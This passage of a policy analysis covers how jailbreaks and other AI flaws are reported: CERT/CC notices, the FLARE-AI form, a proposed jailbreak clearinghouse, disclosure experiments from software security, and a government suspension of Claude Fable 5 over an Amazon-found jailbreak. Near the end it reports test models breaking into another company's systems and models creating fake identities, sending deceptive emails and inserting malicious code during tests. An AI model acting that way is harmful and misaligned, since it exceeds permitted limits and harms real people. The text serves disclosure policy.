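CERT/CC lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown", with no statement. Some of them may have responded, because CERT/CC also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services. It did not name those vendors, so readers cannot tell which companies fixed the problem. Microsoft, whose Copilot appears among the affected chatbots, has no vendor record.

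CERT/CC also notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI 50 days before publication, but Meta only 38 days before and X only 17. X's empty record is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than OpenAI's.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of many recipients

The late notices to Meta and X show that it can be difficult to identify and contact everyone affected by a shared flaw. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, is meant to do this when the reporter first fills in a form.

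Of the twelve existing systems in their survey, three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only CERT/CC's form and Anthropic's vulnerability form on HackerOne did all three, and Anthropic's form covers only its own systems. Yet Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security specialists to have heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

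The 49 experts they consulted between June and August 2025 included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and four from coordinators. Some security researchers tested prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. For instance, developers needed to know which version of a model was involved and whether the user had reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms asked only for the model's name.

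FLARE-AI's compromise is a form that adapts to the answers, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It opens with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs anyone who answers yes to the last question to the appropriate authorities and does not let them submit the material, because possessing it may be illegal, even as evidence.

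The tool then turns the answers into a standardised file that other organisations' software can read. It preselects recipients, including developers, coordinators and incident databases, based on the models the reporter named. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or downloads it and sends it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which limits what an attacker could steal from it.

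Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI on 1 July as a demonstration, with much of its delivery system unfinished (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.

CERT/CC is one of the connected organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports arrive in VINCE, where CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This description predates CISA's move to VINCE-NT. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool produces more reports or faster responses, and a developer that receives a report may still leave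 it unread.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

Coordinated disclosure works best for a flaw that behaves the same way every time in a numbered version of a product that users can update. A language model may refuse a request one time and grant it the next. Developers can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so an outsider who can no longer reproduce a jailbreak may not know whether the company fixed it.

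The cataloguing system is also a poor fit for AI safety findings. Security specialists track software flaws by CVE IDs, entry numbers in a shared public catalogue. In a statement that French quotes, CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID". Neither of CERT/CC's jailbreak notices lists a CVE ID. CISA's system probably would not accept a similar jailbreak today, and it is even less likely to accept a report that a chatbot tends to give bad medical advice.

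Publishing a flaw in a hosted chatbot also does less to protect the public than publishing one in ordinary software. A notice about a flaw in an office program lets millions of users install an update, or switch off the affected feature until there is one. Users of a hosted chatbot can do neither, and the people at risk from a weapons jailbreak may not use the chatbot at all. A notice is more useful to companies that have built products on the model, since they can add their own filters.

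Publication may teach the method to people who want to misuse it, even when a coordinator is involved. For example, CERT/CC's notice about "Time Bandit" described the technique while it still worked, according to BleepingComputer.

CERT/CC reasonably argues that secrecy about flaws in ordinary software often fails anyway. Researchers who see no responsible route to publication tend to publish by themselves, often with working attack code. The same is true of jailbreaks, many of which appear on social media. But CERT/CC's rules on timing don't distinguish well between a jailbreak that helps with chemical weapons and one that produces phishing emails. They call for earlier publication when a threat is especially serious and later publication when the fix is hard, and a universal weapons jailbreak could meet both conditions.

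One solution is for CERT/CC to publish everything except the method, including the affected models, the type of harm and whether each company had replied. Outsiders would then have to trust CERT/CC's testing, which seems acceptable for a weapons jailbreak. A bigger drawback may be that the developer would feel less pressure. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure made software companies release patches much faster, but part of the pressure in such cases comes from the risk that attackers will learn the details. If CERT/CC promised never to reveal them, a company would have only its reputation to worry about.

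### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new organisation that would keep CERT/CC's independence but handle jailbreaks more cautiously. Their clearinghouse would have four jobs:

- **Taking in reports.** It would accept them all year, check the identity of everyone who submitted one, and use the same narrower NDAs that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend to developers.
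- **Grading them.** Outside specialists would check dangerous answers against a common severity scale, which the clearinghouse would develop with the leading developers.
- **Coordinating the response.** It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
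- **Rewarding and publishing.** After the embargo, it would pay the researcher from a fund financed by developers, help with publication, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

This arrangement would address the worst problems with using CERT/CC for jailbreaks. A biologist could judge whether a model's answer was dangerous, and the published statistics would put pressure on slow companies without giving attackers a method. The main drawback is that the identity check would prevent researchers from reporting anonymously, as CERT/CC allows. That may deter those who fear a lawsuit or a ban.

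The proposal is separate from a federal project with a similar name. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency and CISA. The federal clearinghouse deals with flaws that AI can find in other software, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave are concerned with flaws in AI models. *Policy Pulse* says the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and criticises the order for not specifying how the flaws that AI models find should reach defenders. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government had oversold its coordination programme, Gold Eagle, although it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

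A jailbreak clearinghouse would depend heavily on developers, who would have to pay for the bounties, help write the severity scale, share data with competitors and, above all, repair their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an information-sharing agreement with members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they ask for public figures on how much the companies use it. Companies outside the agreement might be the least inclined to join a clearinghouse.

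If a developer refused to take part, the clearinghouse could still accept reports about its models, grade them, warn governments and publish the results. Repair times would be harder to measure, because staff would have to keep testing each reported jailbreak to see whether it still worked, and the developer's terms of service might forbid that. The clearinghouse would then need the same safe-harbor protection as the researchers who send it reports.

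## What software security experiments show about warnings and deadlines

No one appears to have run a controlled study of what happens when researchers report AI flaws to governments. The closest evidence comes from software security, where researchers have randomly varied who receives a warning and economists have measured how publishing flaws changes the speed of repairs.

### Direct warnings and warnings through a response team

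In 2016 Li, Durumeric and colleagues published *You've Got Vulnerability*, an experiment that tested whom to warn about insecure systems. They scanned the internet for three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach, firewalls that were laxer for newer internet addresses (IPv6) than for older ones, and servers that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic. They found about 310,000 affected systems and looked up the address that each network's operator had registered for complaints.

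They then divided these contacts at random. They emailed some operators directly. For others, they wrote to the national computer emergency response team (CERT) of the country concerned, or asked US-CERT, the American government's team, to pass the warning on. A control group received no warning. The firewall experiment had no control group, because the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone before a related study came out, so they used the fix rate from the 25 days before the warnings as a baseline.

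*Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) reports the share of contacts that had fixed at least one system two days after the warnings. For firewalls, the share was 9.8 percent when the contacts themselves received a detailed email, 3.1 percent when the warning went to national teams, and 1.4 percent when it went to US-CERT. For industrial control systems, the figures were 6.8, 1.7 and 1.0 percent. These groups ranged from 174 to 650 contacts.

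The US-CERT results were statistically indistinguishable from sending no warning. Li suspects that US-CERT never forwarded the reports, and one national team that should have heard from it said it had received nothing. Some national teams evidently alerted operators, while others seem to have ignored the researchers.

Direct warnings worked quickly or not at all. In the firewall experiment, warned operators fixed systems no faster than the baseline from the fifth day onward. For industrial control systems, the effect faded over about ten days. Directly warned contacts kept their early lead, and after two weeks their fix rate was 2.4 times the baseline for firewalls and three times the control group's rate for industrial systems. But even the most successful warning got no more than 18 percent of contacts to act, and most of those left some systems unrepaired. A month later the researchers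 sent a second warning to a random half of the contacts who had done nothing, and it made no difference.

Warnings about the traffic-flooding servers had no significant effect through any channel. Their operators replied about as often as the others did, and 15 of the 23 people who wrote back said they were taking action. A friendly reply therefore did not reliably predict that anyone would fix the problem.

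### When the warning never reaches anyone

*Hey, You Have a Problem* describes a similar experiment that Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran in early 2016 on 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most had known flaws in the publishing software WordPress that existing updates would fix. The other 925 had site-specific flaws that their owners probably didn't know about. The researchers randomly split the sites into five equal groups and checked after about a month how many were still vulnerable.

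| Who received the warning | WordPress sites fixed | Sites with specific flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| General addresses at the site | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered owner of the domain | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National CERTs and global coordinators | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

The warnings barely mattered for WordPress, because many owners were updating their software anyway. But for the site-specific flaws, warned owners were almost six times as likely to fix the problem. A jailbreak that only one researcher knows about is more like a site-specific flaw, because the developer has no update to install and no particular reason to look for the problem until somebody reports it.

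Coordinators did much better here than in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They had the highest fix rate for site-specific flaws, although no channel was significantly better than all the others. Each of these groups had only 185 sites, and chance played some part. Nine sites shared a faulty component from another company, which repaired it for all of them at once, and none of the nine was in the control group. Together, the two experiments suggest that a response team can be a good channel if it forwards the report.

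Most warnings failed because nobody read them. Stock and colleagues could confirm only that 2,064 of 35,832 warnings, or 5.8 percent, had reached someone. Owners who read a warning fixed the problem about 40 percent of the time.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) attributes the disappointing results of such campaigns to the difficulty of reaching the right person and then giving them a reason to act. The paper studies quarantine, a much more forceful approach that cuts off a vulnerable system until its owner has fixed it.

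Li's analysis of 760,935 website hijackings, including repeat attacks on the same site, suggests how much a reason to act can matter. Owners cleaned up 43.4 percent of the hijacked sites that Google marked in its search results. They cleaned up 54.6 percent of another group, for which browsers showed visitors a full-page warning and Google also emailed the registered contacts. The rate exceeded 75 percent when Google could reach the owner through its own service for website managers. Google did not assign these treatments at random, and owners who had signed up for the service were probably more attentive to begin with. Still, some owners complained that the public warnings drove away visitors, which a private email does not do.

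### How publication changes the speed of repairs

The 2025 paper *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* distinguishes notification, which tells the owners of existing systems about known flaws, from disclosure, which begins when somebody finds a new flaw. The owner of a vulnerable website can often install someone else's patch, but a software vendor has to write one. Reporting a jailbreak to the model's developer is disclosure, so studies of vendors are a closer comparison than the email experiments.

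*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the main study. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to estimate how public disclosure changed a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on a given day. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly 2.5, so a vendor with a 1 percent daily chance while the flaw was secret, for example, would have a daily chance of nearly 2.5 percent once it was public. Vendors also released patches sooner for severe flaws and responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw.

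These data are observational. Researchers may publish sooner when a flaw is easy to fix or when attackers are already using it, and either could make publication look more effective than it is. The study also measures the effect of publication, while a coordinator hopes the threat of publication will be enough.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best public record of using the threat of publication. In a notice attached to each report, the team gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline.

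Vendors usually fix reported flaws by the deadline. Schoen (2022) examined 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 and found that vendors had fixed 93 percent of them. In the main analysis, 84 percent of fixes arrived within 90 days and another 10 percent within a 14-day grace period. Fixes took 61 days on average, and the annual average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

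Later results are more mixed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* covers 38 flaws reported from June to December of that year. Vendors had resolved 24 within 90 days and 13 later, and one was still open in March 2026. The figures for 2026 look better. By 3 November, the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws listed in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. Vendors had resolved 37 of these on time and three late, and six remained open.

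Five of those six were in Google's own products, including three that the team had reported more than seven months earlier. A publication deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix even when the reporter and the vendor work for the same company.

Project Zero gives every vendor a deadline, so its figures have no comparison group. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as a special case, partly because they expect the team to publish and partly because they trust its work. An unknown researcher who sets the same 90-day deadline should expect a weaker response from vendors.

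### A simple model of deadlines

Vendors have a financial reason to patch slowly, because a quick patch takes engineers away from other work, while attacks on the unpatched product mostly hurt other people. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public-interest body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, and the public body can make it patch sooner by shortening the secrecy period.

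In a simplified model, let C(t) be the cost of finishing the repair by day t, which falls as the vendor takes longer. Let L(t) be the users' losses up to that day, which rise, and let s be the share of those losses that the vendor bears, for example through refunds. The best day for everyone minimises C(t) + L(t), but the vendor picks the day that minimises C(t) + sL(t), so it waits longer when s is smaller.

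The numbers in this example are invented. Users lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and unrepaired, and the vendor bears a tenth of that. If someone publishes the flaw on day 60, attackers learn about it and users' losses rise to $30,000 a day. Angry customers then make the vendor bear a third. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the total assumes the flaw stays secret.

| Day of fix | Repair cost | Users' losses | Total | Vendor's cost, no deadline | Vendor's cost, publication on day 60 |
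|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 930 | 930 |
| 60 | 500 | 600 | 1,100 | 560 | 560 |
| 90 | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 390 | 660 |
| 120 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 320 | 860 |

The total cost to everyone is lowest, at $1.1 million, if the vendor fixes the flaw on day 60. Without a deadline, the vendor waits until day 120, which costs it only $320,000. With a deadline, the same wait would cost it $860,000: $200,000 for the repair, $60,000 as its share of losses during the first 60 days, and $10,000 a day for the next 60. The vendor therefore fixes the flaw on day 60, and nobody has to publish an unrepaired flaw.

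This only works if the vendor believes the reporter will publish. Suppose it thinks the chance is only one in five. Its expected cost of waiting until day 120 falls to $428,000, less than the $560,000 it would pay to fix the flaw by day 60, so it waits. This is one reason for CERT/CC to have a standing 45-day rule rather than negotiate each date.

Deadlines can also backfire. If the vendor can't finish before day 120, publishing on day 60 raises the users' losses from $1.2 million to $2.4 million without speeding up the repair.

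### How much of this applies to AI

AI developers are far easier to identify than the owners of 44,790 websites, so the main obstacle in the email experiments largely disappears. A report may still reach the wrong inbox, and its readers may still have no reason to act, so the advice to contact whoever can make the repair and include the details in the message itself still applies. The finding that reminders are useless is less likely to apply, because it comes from mass emails to network operators. A second message to a different team at an AI company might well work.

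Deadlines should also be more credible because there are few developers. A coordinator that published on time in one case would deal with many of the same companies in the next. However, some flaws transfer between developers' models, which is why *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for coordination. A single deadline may be too short for the slowest company, but publishing when the first company finishes its fix would expose the others.

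For ordinary software, releasing a fix to users can take longer than writing it. Schoen examined 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects and found that developers took 8.8 days on average to produce a public patch and another 37.3 days to release it to users. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can skip much of that second stage because it can change the model for every user at once. A 90-day deadline may therefore be generous if a new filter would block the jailbreak, but too short if the company has to retrain the model. Companies that release model weights for download cannot update the copies that other people already hold.

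It is also much harder to tell whether a developer has fixed an AI flaw. Stock and colleagues could check a WordPress site by testing for a particular faulty file, but an AI developer can block the exact wording in a jailbreak report and leave a slight variation working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly known techniques. Fixing one of these jailbreaks may do little for public safety, even if the developer meets its deadline. A strict deadline could encourage such narrow fixes, because they are quick.

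Some evidence suggests that developers can do better than that. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, Gleave's organisation FAR.AI says its disclosures led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved the safety of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it adds that many of the problems it finds have no technical solution yet. A deadline can't get those problems fixed until a solution exists. Developers also don't publish how long they take to fix jailbreaks, so outsiders can't calculate an AI equivalent of Project Zero's 61 days.

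The case for full publication is weakest for the most dangerous flaws. In the worked example, publishing an unrepaired flaw triples the daily losses. For a jailbreak that provides real help with biological weapons, the increase could be enormous, and the developer might bear little of it because the victims might not be its customers. Carrying out a threat to publish would then be reckless, and a developer that understood this might not believe the threat.

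Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires (Willis, 2025). A coordinator could use the same kind of announcement as a milder threat for a jailbreak, without ever publishing the method.

In the invented example, suppose such an announcement on day 60 gave attackers no useful information but cost the vendor $5,000 a day in lost sales until it fixed the flaw. Fixing it on day 60 would still cost the vendor $560,000, compared with $540,000 on day 90 and $620,000 on day 120. The vendor would choose day 90, which is later than under the threat of full publication but a month earlier than with no pressure. The size of the real penalty is an open question and depends on whether customers, investors or regulators care that a company has left a serious report unanswered.

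In the experiments, warnings sent to US-CERT had no measurable effect, even though it looked like an authoritative channel. A researcher who sends a jailbreak to an AI institute should therefore ask it to confirm when it has told the developer, and contact the developer directly if no confirmation comes.

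## What the American and British AI institutes can do with a report

The American and British AI institutes both have staff who could check a researcher's finding and raise it with a developer that has not answered. Neither institute can make the developer reply, and the American one, CAISI, has no public form for outsiders to submit findings.

### Filing a finding with CAISSI

NIST's main page about CAISI lists one contact, for journalists. Another page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, has a short form for people who want a job, a guest research post or a collaboration with the centre. NIST does not promise on either page to acknowledge a finding, investigate it or pass it on.

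The centre sometimes asks outsiders for evidence on a particular subject. In January 2026 it invited comments on the security of AI agents and encouraged respondents to include case studies (NIST, 2026). Comments were due by 9 March through the government's public consultation website, which is unsuitable for reporting a jailbreak that still works. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gave an email address, but it was for questions and comments about a report on handling AI incidents rather than for reports of flaws.

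Jailbreaks are part of CAISI's work, although it has no form for reporting them. The Commerce Department tasked the centre with identifying vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems, and its listed projects include measuring how easily people can jailbreak models. A researcher can reasonably write to someone on the staff, but will depend on that person's goodwill. An organisation can also seek a formal research agreement, as the nonprofit OpenMined has done, though this suits an institution with years of planned work better than a student with one finding.

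CAISSI's nearest thing to a reporting policy is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. All three are for the organisation running the agent, and they apply only when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The definition excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source". Someone who jailbreaks a model is an adversarial source, so the document does not seem to cover jailbreaks.

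### What the testing agreements allow

CAISI's access to companies comes from voluntary agreements. By June 2026 it had announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine (2026) describes as covering tests before release, assessments after release, and research. The assessments after release matter most to outside researchers, who usually find flaws in models that are already on sale. CAISI staff who received a jailbreak report could try it on the model and take the result to their contacts at the company. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the company sent only an automated reply. It might find the same report harder to ignore if it came from a government partner.

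A company could ignore a finding that CAISI, the American institute, passes on to it, because companies take part "on a voluntary basis", as NIST puts it. CAISI also has a reason not to embarrass these companies, because it relies on them for early access to their next models.

An institute can do some of its work without the developer's help. On 23 July 2026, the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, four days before the planned release of its weights. Neither institute had access to the model before its launch. *Policy Pulse* reports that K3 failed all 41 tasks that required it to run its own code on a realistic target, while leading models succeeded on an average of 20. The institutes could similarly check a reported jailbreak by using the product as any customer can. If the developer still did nothing, they could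 publish their findings.

### CAISSI's troubles in 2026

CAISSI appears to have given up that last option. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. It had not resumed by 8 November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and the reason for the halt remains unclear.

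The centre continues to publish guidance, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users, according to NIST. Unlike guidance, a published assessment can name a company that has left a flaw unfixed.

CAISI has also had a difficult year inside the government. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Developers could give access up to 30 days ahead and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use (S&P Global, 2026). The order also called for a classified benchmark, due by 1 August, to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered". NIST was one of five bodies responsible for it, alongside the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office. Because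 the benchmark is classified, an outside researcher cannot use it to judge whether a flaw in a particular model would interest the government.

The White House left CAISSI out of Gold Eagle, the programme it launched on 14 July to coordinate the response to AI-discovered software flaws. *Policy Pulse* treats this as a problem for the whole federal effort, because the people who test the models are not part of the body that is supposed to act on the results. CAISSI's director, Chris Fall, resigned six days after the launch. An earlier director, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week in April. The head of NIST now runs the centre as well.

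Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If an outside researcher reports a serious finding, the centre's closeness to the White House could bring it to powerful people sooner, but the response could depend on how those people feel about the company.

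The government was already withholding findings about AI flaws before this happened. In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme run with the company Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar software. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, some of which got a system to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found that some categories in NIST's own framework of AI risks were too vague to use.

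NIST never published the report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it because they wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden too, so a change of government may not solve the problem.

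The work may still have helped, since company representatives attended the exercise and could have fixed the flaws it found. But other developers with similar flaws, and customers choosing between products, learned nothing. If 40 invited experts could not get their results published through a NIST programme, someone who sends the centre one unsolicited jailbreak cannot count on a public result either.

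### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the American government received a report about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and acted on it in about a day. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June. It was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, but Fable had much stronger safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next as close to an accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day.

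Other accounts suggest the report was less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials that evening to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called. Fortune (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

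Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving access to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut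 off access for everyone.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to send such a letter, and they did not review this one. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The legal powers behind it were not designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and earlier court decisions have treated published computer code as protected speech.

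Anthropic did not think that the jailbreak justified suspending access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that publicly available models could find the same minor software flaws. Its later tests supported the second claim. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including much weaker ones. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders would ask.

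Officials disagreed, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view the danger was the capability of the model behind the safeguards, whereas Anthropic was measuring how much the jailbreak added to tools anyone could use. Both concerns are reasonable, since a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model may do no harm itself but suggest that someone could find a broader one. Fortune also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak.

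It is hard to tell how much Amazon's report influenced the decision. Kessler told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and named CAISSI as the part of the department that does such assessments. Herrera and Nolan add that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released, and that the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The report may have triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted.

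**What changed at Anthropic.** The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company had done in the meantime and what it promised to do next:

- It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.
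- It opened the reporting programme for hacking-related jailbreaks, and began drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.
- It announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
- It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

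Much changed in less than three weeks, and some of the changes help researchers who have never spoken to an official. But few people who report flaws have Amazon's advantages. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive could raise a flaw with a cabinet secretary on the same day he mentioned it to the White House. Anthropic had considered the finding and judged it minor, so this also wasn't a case of a company failing to respond. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated".

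Researchers should also consider that they cannot choose the remedy when they report a flaw to the government. In this episode, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Anthropic's model for more than two weeks over a technique that may have given attackers nothing new. After seeing this, developers may answer outside researchers faster, or they may become more reluctant to confirm in writing that a jailbreak works.

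### What Congress and the White House have proposed

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would give researchers an official place to send reports, which they now lack. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross offered in June, would have NIST run a programme for voluntary reports of AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. The bill defines a flaw almost exactly as Longpre and colleagues do.

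NIST would first bring together companies, academics, nonprofits and agencies to agree on terms, ways of measuring severity, and norms for when to publish. It would also have to create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution maintain the database. NIST would report to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law.

The bill would not require a developer to answer a report, fix a flaw or even look at the database, and it sets no deadline for NIST to pass anything on. It could still help someone whose emails have gone unanswered, because a standard entry in a national database would be much better evidence of a warning than a message in their outbox.

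NIST may struggle to run such a database. It already manages the National Vulnerability Database, where it adds severity scores and other details to public records of software flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, a May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the backlog of records awaiting these details grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. In the auditors' own tests, independent evaluators gave consistent severity scores only 12 percent of the time. Jailbreaks are probably harder to score than ordinary bugs, as the argument over Fable suggests.

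Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. The Department of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking that ability and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Further proposals would create a federal regulator for advanced AI.

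The White House has concentrated on what companies should tell the government. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) recounts that the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for the government to include AI in its incident response plans. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the administration's AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and discussed progress towards national reporting standards for AI developers. The task force also considered how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new mandate.

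None of these proposals would require developers to answer outsiders. The strictest would make developers answer to a federal agency, which could then decide whether a researcher's report was worth pursuing. If reporting were mandatory, governments would also need people who can act on the reports. Slides from a NIST workshop in May warn governments not to assume that reporting rules can replace the ability to respond.

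### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it has no statutory power over developers, but it has much more money, and leading developers let it test their models. Anthropic named it among the organisations that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to *Policy Pulse*, the institute also found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours of getting access. It should therefore have little trouble checking a jailbreak that someone else has found.

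In a joint blog post in 2025, the British institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, argued that developers could adapt the disclosure practices used for software flaws to jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses, and invite the public to report them. Developers do not have to follow this advice.

British researchers may also face legal risk when they look for flaws. The government plans to add a defence for security researchers to its computer misuse law, but *Policy Pulse* cites reporting that the defence would cover only about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. Those it covered would have to stop as soon as they identified a weakness, without confirming it or assessing how serious it was, which would make their findings easier for a company to dismiss.

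The institute puts pressure on companies mainly by publishing its findings. In August 2026 it disclosed that models had taken 19 harmful actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes fake online identities, deceptive emails and an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute cautioned that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate cases.

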